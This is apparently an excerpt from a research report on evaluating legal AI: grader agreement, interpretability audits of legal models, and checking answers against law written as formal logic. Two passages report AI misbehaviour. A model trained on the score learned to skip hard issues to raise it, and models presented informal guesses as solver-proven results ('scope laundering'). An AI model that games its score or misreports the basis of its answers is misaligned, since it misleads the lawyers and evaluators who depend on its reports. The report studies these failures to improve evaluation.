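The trees also show how errors spread. When GPT-4.1 correctly decided all the smaller issues it covered, it was right about the larger issue above them 92 percent of the time. This fell to 58 percent when it covered none of the smaller issues, and to 34 percent when it covered some but got at least one wrong. An answer that skips a difficult issue therefore tends to score better than one that addresses it and gets it wrong. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximize the score, it learned to skip difficult issues. Its total rose from 4.02 to 4.81, but it covered fewer issues. A lawyer would often prefer an answer that raises an issue and gets it wrong, because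 the lawyer can then see the issue and check it.

The method takes the court's judgment as the answer key, so a good argument that the court didn't discuss gets no credit. Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which the judge has discretion, such as over the length of a prison sentence. This makes the scores cleaner but removes many of the questions on which lawyers reasonably disagree. They didn't score citations, because they had found at least 25 Supreme Court cases that stand for the same rule, and each judgment cites only one or two of them.

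### Good reasons and right predictions

Checking only the outcome may reveal little about the reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested this on 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases the court asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

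Using three prompts, GPT-5.4 read the facts, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court would find a violation. Three senior law students compared its assessments with the court's in 22 of the cases and scored how fully the model had carried out each step. Three model graders (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) did the same.

| Prompt | Students' score (out of 5) | Model graders' score (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
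|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on the steps | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps drawn from the court's own guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

GPT-5.4 reasoned best with the expert's steps, but its predictions were no better. The court found a violation in 77 percent of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right as often as GPT-5.4 with either set of steps. Across 60 scored answers, the correlation between the quality of the reasoning and a correct prediction was 0.08. A modest link could easily go undetected in a sample this small, and GPT-5.4 wasn't given the parties' arguments, which the court had. Even so, a high rate of correct predictions in this test isn't evidence of good reasoning.

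Given the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 made three mistakes in analyzing *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. It wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawful interference, then moved on to the next step. If the interference had been unlawful, the analysis should have ended there with a violation. It also gave weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling that a higher court had overturned. On the last step, it missed the practical point that decided the case, which was that photocopies can hide messages from outside and prison staff can't be expected to check large numbers of them.

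The students and graders saw only GPT-5.4's final assessment. The model also generated hidden reasoning, averaging between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens per case, which OpenAI doesn't release. Their scores therefore measure how good the stated reasons are, whether or not those reasons produced the prediction.

### How far model graders agree with lawyers

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. If two graders each pass 90 percent of answers at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

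$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The two random graders score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works for scores on a scale too.

Two newer tests report kappa for graders with detailed rubrics. In *LexRubric* (2026), the open model Qwen3.6-27B agreed with legal experts on 79 percent of rubric items. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three models each scored 341 items, and each model matched the attorneys' majority verdict at least as well as individual attorneys did.

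| Test | Agreement among people | Agreement between model graders and people |
|---|---|---|
| *CourtReasoner* | 67–92%, not corrected for chance | Rank correlation from −0.60 to 0.97 |
| LEGIT | Alpha 0.87 | Alpha 0.62–0.74 for GPT and Gemini models |
| Human rights cases | Alpha 0.09 | Rank correlation 0.16–0.33 |
| *LexRubric* | Not compared here | Kappa 0.59 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | Kappa 0.64 with the majority | Kappa 0.71–0.73 with the majority |

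Much of the variation comes from what the graders had to decide. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it is a narrow task. The Korean lawyers sometimes differed on single issues, but their total scores for an answer agreed closely. Rating the quality of an argument from 0 to 4 requires much broader judgment. In *CourtReasoner*, Claude 3.7 was too inconsistent to rely on for grading the validity of GPT-4o's arguments. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the lawyers' when GPT-4o argued the losing side, and zero when GPT-4o argued the winning side.

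Lee and colleagues directly tested the effect of narrow questions. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an alpha of 0.82 when they marked answers issue by issue, but 0.26 when they gave each answer a single score from 0 to 10, even though they were given the whole judgment.

The human rights result needs careful interpretation. Raina and colleagues conclude that their graders were consistent with one another but were a poor substitute for people. For depth of reasoning, alpha was 0.41 among the graders and 0.09 among the students. The students' scores were usually within a point of each other, but since nearly all of them were 4 or 5, chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

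Scores that noisy limit how well any grader can match them. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r=0.09$ and three students, the reliability of the students' average is about 0.23. Even a perfect grader's expected correlation with that average is at most the square root of this, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks respectable against that limit, though the limit is a rough estimate from a small sample. The study shows that these graders and students disagreed, but not which of them judged the reasoning better.

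Human verdicts are an unreliable standard even in *Legal Research Bench*. Individual attorneys agreed with the majority on 83.4 percent of items. If the majority included each attorney's own vote, the three attorneys must have split two to one on about half of the items.

### When the grader makes the same mistake

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they can learn the same errors. A grading model trained on decades of opinions applying *Casey*, and on little about *Dobbs*, may approve an answer that applies the undue burden standard for the same reason the legal tool wrote it.

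Suppose the tool gives 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. A grader that misses a tenth of errors at random will pass about 2 of the 20. But if 10 of the wrong answers rest on a mistaken rule that the grader also applies, it will pass those 10 and about 1 of the other 10. A second grader with the same training would catch most of the random misses but still pass the 10 answers that rest on the mistaken rule.

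LEGIT offers some evidence of this. The GPT and Gemini graders agreed more with one another (alpha of 0.68 to 0.87) than with the lawyers (0.62 to 0.74). Lee and colleagues examined Gemini 2.0 Flash's mistakes and found that it was too lenient. It often gave credit for a legal concept that merely resembled the right one, and it rarely withheld credit that was due. The models' scores are therefore probably too high.

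The same model often has several roles in one test. For LEGIT, Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts, built the issue trees and graded the answers. It was also one of the 12 models tested, and came second, ahead of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lee and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by correcting the 300 test cases by hand. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), language models planted flaws in contracts and Gemini confirmed that the flaws were real. Gemini 2.5 Flash was then one of the four models tested on finding the flaws, and also one of the two graders. Three specialists in language technology did most of the human checking, while a legal expert confirmed only that the categories of flaw were realistic.

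Panels of graders help with some of these problems. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which covers exam-style tasks for judges, averages the scores of four models and hides which model wrote each answer, so that graders can't use this information to favor their own family. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, cites a finding that agreement with expert marks, measured by a version of kappa, was up to 0.15 higher for three pooled graders than for the best one alone. Pooling averages out the quirks of individual models but doesn't remove errors that all of them share.

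A rubric written from a judgment is a stronger safeguard because the grader can compare the answer with the court's conclusion without knowing the law. But a lawyer usually consults a research tool before any court has decided the case, so there is no judgment to base a rubric on. A model grader built into the tool would have to rely on its own understanding of the law, and it may share errors with the model that wrote the answer.

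### Looking for reasons inside the computation

A model's written reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, therefore looked for legal errors in how a model's output depends on the phrases in a case. They hid every combination of phrases and recorded the model's score for a criminal charge, such as "Assault". The score is the log-odds measure that ContextCite uses, summed over the charge's tokens.

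From these scores they calculate interactions. For a set of phrases $S$, the interaction is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the score when only the phrases in $T$ are visible. Suppose the score is 0 with both of two phrases hidden, 1 with either one visible and 5 with both. The interaction of the pair is $5-1-1+0=3$, the part of the score that neither phrase produces alone. Shapley values would give each phrase 2.5 and hide this.

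This is an AND interaction because it takes effect only when all its phrases are visible. Chen and colleagues also use OR interactions, which take effect when at least one phrase is visible. If the score is 4 with either phrase alone and 4 with both, describing it takes three AND interactions (4, 4 and −4) but only one OR interaction of 4. Their software divides the score between the two kinds so that the total strength of the interactions is as small as possible.

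They then asked whether each interaction made legal sense. Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases in each case, and 16 legal experts and volunteers, including three experienced criminal trial judges, sorted them by majority vote:

- A relevant phrase is a direct reason for the charge.
- An irrelevant phrase describes the circumstances, such as the time of day.
- A forbidden phrase should not count, for example because it describes what someone else did.

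An AND interaction is reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' shares are reliable. The final measure is the reliable share of the total strength, ignoring plus and minus signs:

$$s=\frac{\sum|\text{reliable effects}|}{\sum|\text{all effects}|}$$

If a model has a reliable interaction of 3 and unreliable ones of −2 and 1, its share is 3/6, or 50 percent.

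### The man with the shovel

In the paper's main example, Andy, Bob and Charlie had an argument. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English-language legal text, correctly answered that Andy's crime was assault.

Some of its reasons were good. "Slightly injured" added 0.47 to the score for "Assault" and "bit" added 0.33. But "with a shovel" added 0.93 and "injuring" added 0.19, though both describe Bob's attack, while "death" subtracted 1.04. Bob's acts therefore had large effects in both directions, but these three effects together added only 0.08. The reliable share was 41.5 percent. BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, also chose the right charge, with a reliable share of 44.5 percent.

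Chen and colleagues ran the audit on these two models and two general ones, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 cases from each of five collections, and tested each legal model only on cases in its own language. Neither the general models nor the legal ones did well, and overall more than half of the interactions were unreliable. The shares for individual cases vary widely:

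| Case | SaulLM-7B | BAI-Law-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Axe and shovel | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Punch that caused a coma | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Killing with a kitchen knife | 66.1% | 87.1% |
| Fraud on a man who wanted easy money | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Theft through a mobile phone | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| Fist fight that ended in a death | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Thief stabbed during a dispute over his theft | 63.7% | 31.9% |
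| False offer to clear a criminal record | 52.5% | 42.2% |

The researchers looked for hidden flaws by using only cases that the models had judged correctly and adding irrelevant words, such as emotional descriptions, to some of them. The table therefore covers stress tests, not a sample of ordinary cases.

### What the exact fit proves

Chen and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Whichever phrases are hidden, the interactions whose phrases are all visible add up exactly to the model's score. They treat this as at least a partial guarantee that the interactions represent the model's own patterns of inference.

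But the theorem holds for any set of scores, including random ones. Suppose the score is 7 with only the first of two phrases present, −3 with only the second, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The interactions are then 7, −3 and −2, which add up to 2. Ten phrases produce 1,024 scores, and the method has about 2,000 interactions to fit them with, so an exact fit is guaranteed whatever scores the model gives.

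Sparsity could make the explanation informative. In a sparse explanation, a few interactions account for nearly everything, which would not be true of random scores. Chen and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that interactions are sparse under certain assumptions, one of which is that the model grows more confident as more of the text is revealed. That assumption is doubtful in law, where one additional fact can defeat a claim.

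They also measured sparsity and found that only about 0.5 percent of interactions had a substantial effect, but small effects can add up. In the case of the punch, SaulLM's 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078, for a total of about 3.9. The other 1,998 averaged 0.005, for a total of about 10. Many of the weak effects presumably cancel in any one text, but the reliable share leaves out nearly all of them, so it describes only part of the model's behavior.

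Some of the sparsity also comes from the method. To hide a phrase, the software replaces its embeddings with fixed baseline values, which Chen and colleagues trained to produce the sparsest interactions. They chose the split between AND and OR interactions for a similar reason. These choices make the explanation easier to read, but they also make its simplicity weaker evidence that the model is simple. Another baseline could produce different interactions and a different reliable share from the same model.

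### Whether the labels measure bad reasoning

A model that handles a case correctly can still do badly on this check. Suppose the input says that Charlie died, but the words describing Bob's blow are hidden. Andy could then be the killer, so the model might reasonably lower its score for "Assault" by 1. Once the blow is visible, it is clear that Bob was responsible, and the model raises the score by 1 again. On the full text, the death has no effect on Andy's charge, which is correct. But the method records an interaction of −1 for "death" and one of +1 for "death" with "hit", and counts both as unreliable because they contain forbidden phrases.

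Chen and colleagues found that positive and negative interactions canceled each other by more than 60 percent in nearly every combination of model and dataset, which they interpret as a sign of noise or ambiguity. Some of the cancellation may be, but a correction like this one would also appear as cancellation.

The labels are sometimes questionable too. In the first fraud case in the table, the method treats the phrase "false information" as irrelevant, although deceiving the victim is central to fraud. SaulLM's use of this phrase had a strength of 0.26, all of which counted against the model. The annotators followed the rule that only direct reasons for the charge are relevant, and people could reasonably apply that rule differently.

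The paper also claims that its results challenge the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning, because most of the interactions involved only a few phrases. But the prompt asked for the charge in one word and ended with "The specific charge is", so the models could not reason in writing before answering. This matters most for the DeepSeek model, which was trained to do so. All four models are also small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and much weaker than the ones that now power legal research tools. Researchers could repeat the audit on a larger model, but the computation required would limit them to a few phrases per case, as with exact Shapley values.

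The paper's most convincing evidence of bad reasoning doesn't depend on interactions. In one case, two men with a knife robbed someone who was walking home from work. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's job doesn't affect whether this was robbery, so the model shouldn't have relied on it.

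The reliable share was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. It was 82.6 percent for the lawyer and 84.2 percent for the policeman, where the answer was right, and 82.9 percent for the programmer, where it was wrong. Changing the victim's job and asking again exposed the error in two runs. A law firm could run the same test on a commercial tool whose internals it can't see. It would change a fact that should make no difference, or one that should, and check whether the answer responds as the law requires.

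## Checking answers against law written as formal logic

Two language models can make the same mistake about the law, so one is an unreliable check on the other. A logic solver is a program that works out whether a set of exact statements can all be true together. It doesn't learn from text, so it can't pick up the same mistake that way. To use a solver on a legal answer, someone first has to write the law and the facts as exact statements, and most of the errors arise in this step.

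### A tenant who withholds rent

Suppose a statute allows a tenant to withhold rent if a defect in the home is serious, the tenant has told the landlord about it, and 14 days have passed since then. A tenant with a broken boiler told her landlord 10 days ago, and the legal research tool answers that she may withhold rent. An engineer can check this answer in four steps:

1. Translate the rule into logic.
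2. Translate the facts.
3. Let the solver derive what follows.
4. Compare the result with the tool's answer.

Let $S$ mean that the defect is serious, $N$ that the landlord knows about it, $d$ the number of days since the tenant reported it, and $W$ that she may withhold rent. The rule becomes

$$W\leftrightarrow S\wedge N\wedge(d\ge 14)$$

The facts are that $S$ and $N$ are true and $d=10$. Since 10 is less than 14, $W$ is false, and the tool's answer is wrong.

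The engineer usually combines the last two steps by asking the solver whether the rule, the facts and the answer can all be true together. If they can't, the answer contradicts the law as translated. If they can, the engineer replaces the answer with its opposite and asks again. If the opposite can't be true, the answer follows from the rule and the facts. If either the answer or its opposite could be true, the rule and the facts don't settle the question, as would happen here if nobody knew when the tenant told the landlord.

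A solver can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of statements that conflict with one another. If the engineer has entered each condition separately, the core in this case contains the 14-day requirement, the fact that 10 days have passed, and the answer, so a lawyer can see which condition failed.

The double arrow means "if and only if", while the statute uses only the word "if". With a one-way arrow from the three conditions to $W$, the solver would not reject the answer, because the tenant might have some other right to withhold rent. Most lawyers would probably read the statute as excluding any other right, but even for a rule this small, the translator has to choose a reading and write it into the formula.

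### Three ways to break the check

Deciding whether a defect is "serious" takes judgment. A boiler that fails in January is probably a serious defect, but the same failure in July may not be. Someone has to set $S$ to true or false before the solver runs, and the solver accepts either value. The word's open texture therefore remains, now affecting the input.

An exception may also appear in another statute. Suppose a public health law cuts the waiting period to three days when a home has no heating in winter. The tool's answer was then correct, and the solver rejected it because nobody had translated the second statute.

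Finally, the translation can be wrong. If the translator counts the days from when the boiler broke, three weeks ago, then $d$ is 21 and the solver confirms that the tenant may withhold rent. Every step of its derivation is valid, but the original 14-day rule doesn't allow this.

The solver therefore guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the translated rule and facts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) assigns the logic to a small trusted program and treats the language model that translates the law as a random process that may give different results each time. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests its translated statutes on known cases to see whether the right provisions apply. Such tests can reveal errors, but only in the situations they include.

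### From hand-written programs to language models

People were translating law into formal logic by hand before language models existed. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states rules and facts and the software searches for a proof of whatever the user asks. People have also translated statutes into Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021 and that follows the way statutes state a general rule and then its exceptions.

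SARA, a dataset from 2020, let researchers measure how well language models could take over this work. It contains nine sections of US federal tax law and 376 invented cases. In 100 of the cases, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. Its creators translated all of it into Prolog by hand. They also edited the statutes to remove ambiguity and make them self-contained, so vague terms and exceptions in other laws cause few problems.

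*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compares direct answers with translation into Prolog on the 100 tax calculations. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run properly within 10 seconds, the case counted as unanswered.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
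| o3, translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

Translation reduced the number of wrong answers for both models, although GPT-5 also gave far fewer right ones when it had to translate the statutes. Users can see when a program fails to run, but a wrong amount of tax looks just like a right one. In the last row, GPT-5 used the hand-translated statutes and received five similar cases with their translations. The statutes were already translated correctly, so the nine wrong answers must have come from GPT-5's translation of the cases.

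Requiring two methods to agree made the system even more cautious. Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if its direct calculation matched the result from the hand-translated statutes. Under this rule, the system got 47 cases right and none wrong, and left 53 for a human expert.

### Choosing the rule and encoding the facts

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. In one version, the model receives the rules and the facts of a case and has to translate both into Prolog. The best model got 44 percent of the hardest tax calculations right, and the best score on the hardest housing questions was about 47 out of 100. These figures come from small sets of tasks chosen for difficulty and models that are now at least a year old, so they don't measure how often current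 models fail on ordinary questions.

The main kind of error differed by task. In housing law, at least 93 percent of the failures that the researchers examined came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was getting a fact wrong, such as a person's filing status. With baggage fees, most programs had the right rule and facts but set up the calculation incorrectly. A solver would run all of these programs without reporting an error.

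Writing the law as logic didn't always improve accuracy. All eight general-purpose models did better on the hard housing questions when they wrote Prolog than when they answered directly. But on hard yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 when it answered directly and no more than 44 with Prolog.

Some of the benefit may also be available without formal logic. A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models search the statute and run calculations as they worked. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax calculations rose from 30 to 60 percent, but the accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34 to 11 percent. A strong model may therefore mostly need a good way to find the right provision. However, this method doesn't produce a translated statute that a lawyer could inspect and reuse.

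### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Contracts rely heavily on assumptions that every reader makes. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) took 400 pairs, each with a clause from a real non-disclosure agreement and a conclusion that might follow from it. Earlier annotators had labeled these pairs, and the researchers judged them again by strict logic. In 71 pairs, the annotators had decided that the conclusion followed, but by strict logic the clause didn't settle whether the conclusion was true.

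One clause allowed the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient can't use it for any purpose the agreement doesn't state. Strictly, this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A solver can't reach the lawyer's conclusion unless someone adds that assumption, and people don't always agree on which assumptions are acceptable. Two annotators using the strict definition gave the same label 81 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.63).

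Language models often added assumptions that had no basis in the text. One clause required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and obligations that would outlast the contract.

Wang and colleagues then ran each model's translation through Z3, a widely used solver, and compared the output with the result the model had reported. All five models sometimes reported a definite result when Z3 had found the question unsettled. The rate ranged from 15 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 53 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 29 percent if programs that didn't work are excluded. The researchers call this *scope laundering*, because it makes an informal guess look like the result of a formal proof.

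When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a result itself, its guess was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent for the solver working from Claude's translations. The solver reached fewer definite answers because many translations lacked an assumption that the conclusion needed. For a lawyer, though, a guess presented as proved is worse than one presented as a guess. A legal tool can prevent this by running the solver itself and showing the user its output directly, but the translations would still contain errors.

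### Nine translations of the same article

Comparing several translations of the same law can reveal errors without a correct version to check against. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions across trees. A solver then searched for combinations of facts for which two trees gave different results.

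Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination. Pairs with more matching conditions disagreed slightly more often than pairs with fewer, so a lawyer reading two similar translations side by side could easily miss the difference.

Some disagreements between the translations reflected real uncertainty in the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act restricts systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four of the translations limited the exception to lawfully acquired data and so banned a system sold to police forces for this purpose, while four others exempted any police use and so didn't ban it. The European Commission and civil society groups also disagree about what this wording means.

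Others were plain mistakes. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms they had no chance to negotiate. In an invented case, a gym manager made up a clause on the spot limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500, and could not prove that the customer had negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's translation did not count the clause as unfair, because it required both that the business had drafted the term in advance and that the business could not prove negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair explain that the second condition is a rule about who has to prove that a term was negotiated, and shouldn't have been an extra requirement.

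Comparing two translations can't reveal an error they share. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a term that nobody negotiated, although the law gives advance drafting only as an example. The models also received only one article at a time, so all nine translations would miss an exception in another article, just as the rent check missed the public health law.

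### Checking a notice about food benefits

An agency that refuses someone a benefit usually has to give a reason, and a solver can check whether that reason fits the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) applies this check to CalFresh, California's food assistance program. OpenAI's o1 translated the state's eligibility rules into formal logic, and the system stored each rule with a reference to its source. For each of 50 cases from published appeal decisions, o1 then translated the agency's explanation, and the system added the facts and the outcome.

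In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. The limit in the translated case was $2,082. The relevant rule was

$$\text{income}>\text{limit}\rightarrow\text{not eligible}$$

The solver found the notice consistent with this rule. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the explanation unchanged, the solver reported a contradiction and identified section 63-409.111 of the state manual, which contains the rule.

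They created a contradictory version of every case in this way. The solver classified 97.7 percent of the original and altered cases correctly. It was less accurate at identifying the provision involved, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. More than one core can explain a contradiction, so the provisions it lists are a starting point for a reviewer.

The reversed outcomes in this test are obvious errors, and each case depended on a single provision. Real notices can contain errors that are harder to catch. For example, the San Diego decision mentions a second, lower income limit of $1,354, and the higher limit applies only to some households. The man's income was over both limits, but an income of $1,700 would fall between them, so the result would depend on which one applied. If the translated facts contained the wrong limit, the solver would accept the wrong outcome.

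Another limitation is that the rule denies benefits to people over the limit but doesn't guarantee benefits to anyone below it. By itself, it is consistent with refusing someone with an income of $1,000. To catch that refusal, the system would need either a rule stating when a household must receive benefits, or a translation that treats "your income exceeds the limit" as a factual claim and compares it with the person's actual income. Wrongful refusals are the errors applicants most need such a system to find, and the reversed outcomes in the test don't show how well it would find them.

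### Tax forms

The best results so far come from tax forms. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 26 forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean. Each calculated cell on a form became a separate function. The system ran the program on sample returns, compared every cell with the expected value, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong result. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had prepared independently.

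| Model | Model alone, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program after ordinary debugging | Program after cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Each figure is the percentage of tax year 2025 returns with every checked value correct. Most of GPT-6's improvement came simply from writing a program, since its first attempt already reached 95 percent. Cell-by-cell repair helped some models, but both Claude models did better with ordinary debugging. The comparison with the models working alone may not be exact, because the percentages imply 50 returns in the first column and 40 in the others.

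A single wrong function can make many returns wrong. For tax year 2024, GPT-5.5's program got only 35 percent of returns right, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line for everyone who was due a refund.

Even a perfect score leaves part of the program untested. The 51 test returns for 2024 used nearly all the cells but only 73 percent of the *branches*, the alternative paths a calculation can take for different taxpayers. A mistake that affects only widowed taxpayers, for example, will go unnoticed if no test return involves one.

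To look for such mistakes, Han and colleagues sampled 50 functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and used Claude Code to compare them with a reference program. It proved that 43 of them agree with the reference program on every input, and it found inputs on which the other seven differ. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of those seven cases. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong because it used $400,000 instead of $200,000 for certain widowed taxpayers. The proof system could show that the two programs differed, but someone had to read the tax instructions to find out which was right. If both programs had contained the wrong amount, the proof of equivalence would have succeeded.

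### Which areas of law suit this method

Tax forms are easier to translate than statutes because officials have already done much of the interpreting. Han and colleagues point out that the forms are written for ordinary taxpayers, use concrete terms, and gather each year's changes in one place. But the forms have less legal authority than the statutes. If a form misstates the law, even a perfect translation will repeat the mistake.

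The method should also work well for fee schedules, filing deadlines and benefits with fixed income limits, if someone has collected all the relevant rules. The Texas limits on nurses' non-compete clauses would be easy to translate because each is exact. A solver can help much less with the Austin engineer's case, which depends on whether the restrictions are reasonable.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about EU data protection law. One AI agent drafted each translation, four others checked it, and people reviewed the results. The translations were most reliable for rules with explicit conditions that trigger them, and less reliable for absolute rights, narrow exceptions, and duties that someone breaks by failing to act. Most errors came from deciding what to represent and how broadly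 to define it, rather than from faulty logic, so more powerful solvers would not have prevented them.

Software suits formal proof much better than law does. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. For a library for RISC-V chips, for example, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to take years, and the proof for an earlier operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

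Such a property can be stated exactly because a programming language has precise rules about which parts of memory a program may use. People can still choose the wrong property to prove, and a library without memory errors may have other faults. But code is already written in a formal language, so the proof applies to the code the computer runs, as long as the proof's model of the language and the machine is accurate. A court, by contrast, applies the statute rather than a formal translation of it. Even if a solver has checked the translated rent rule carefully, a judge will still have to decide whether the broken boiler was serious.
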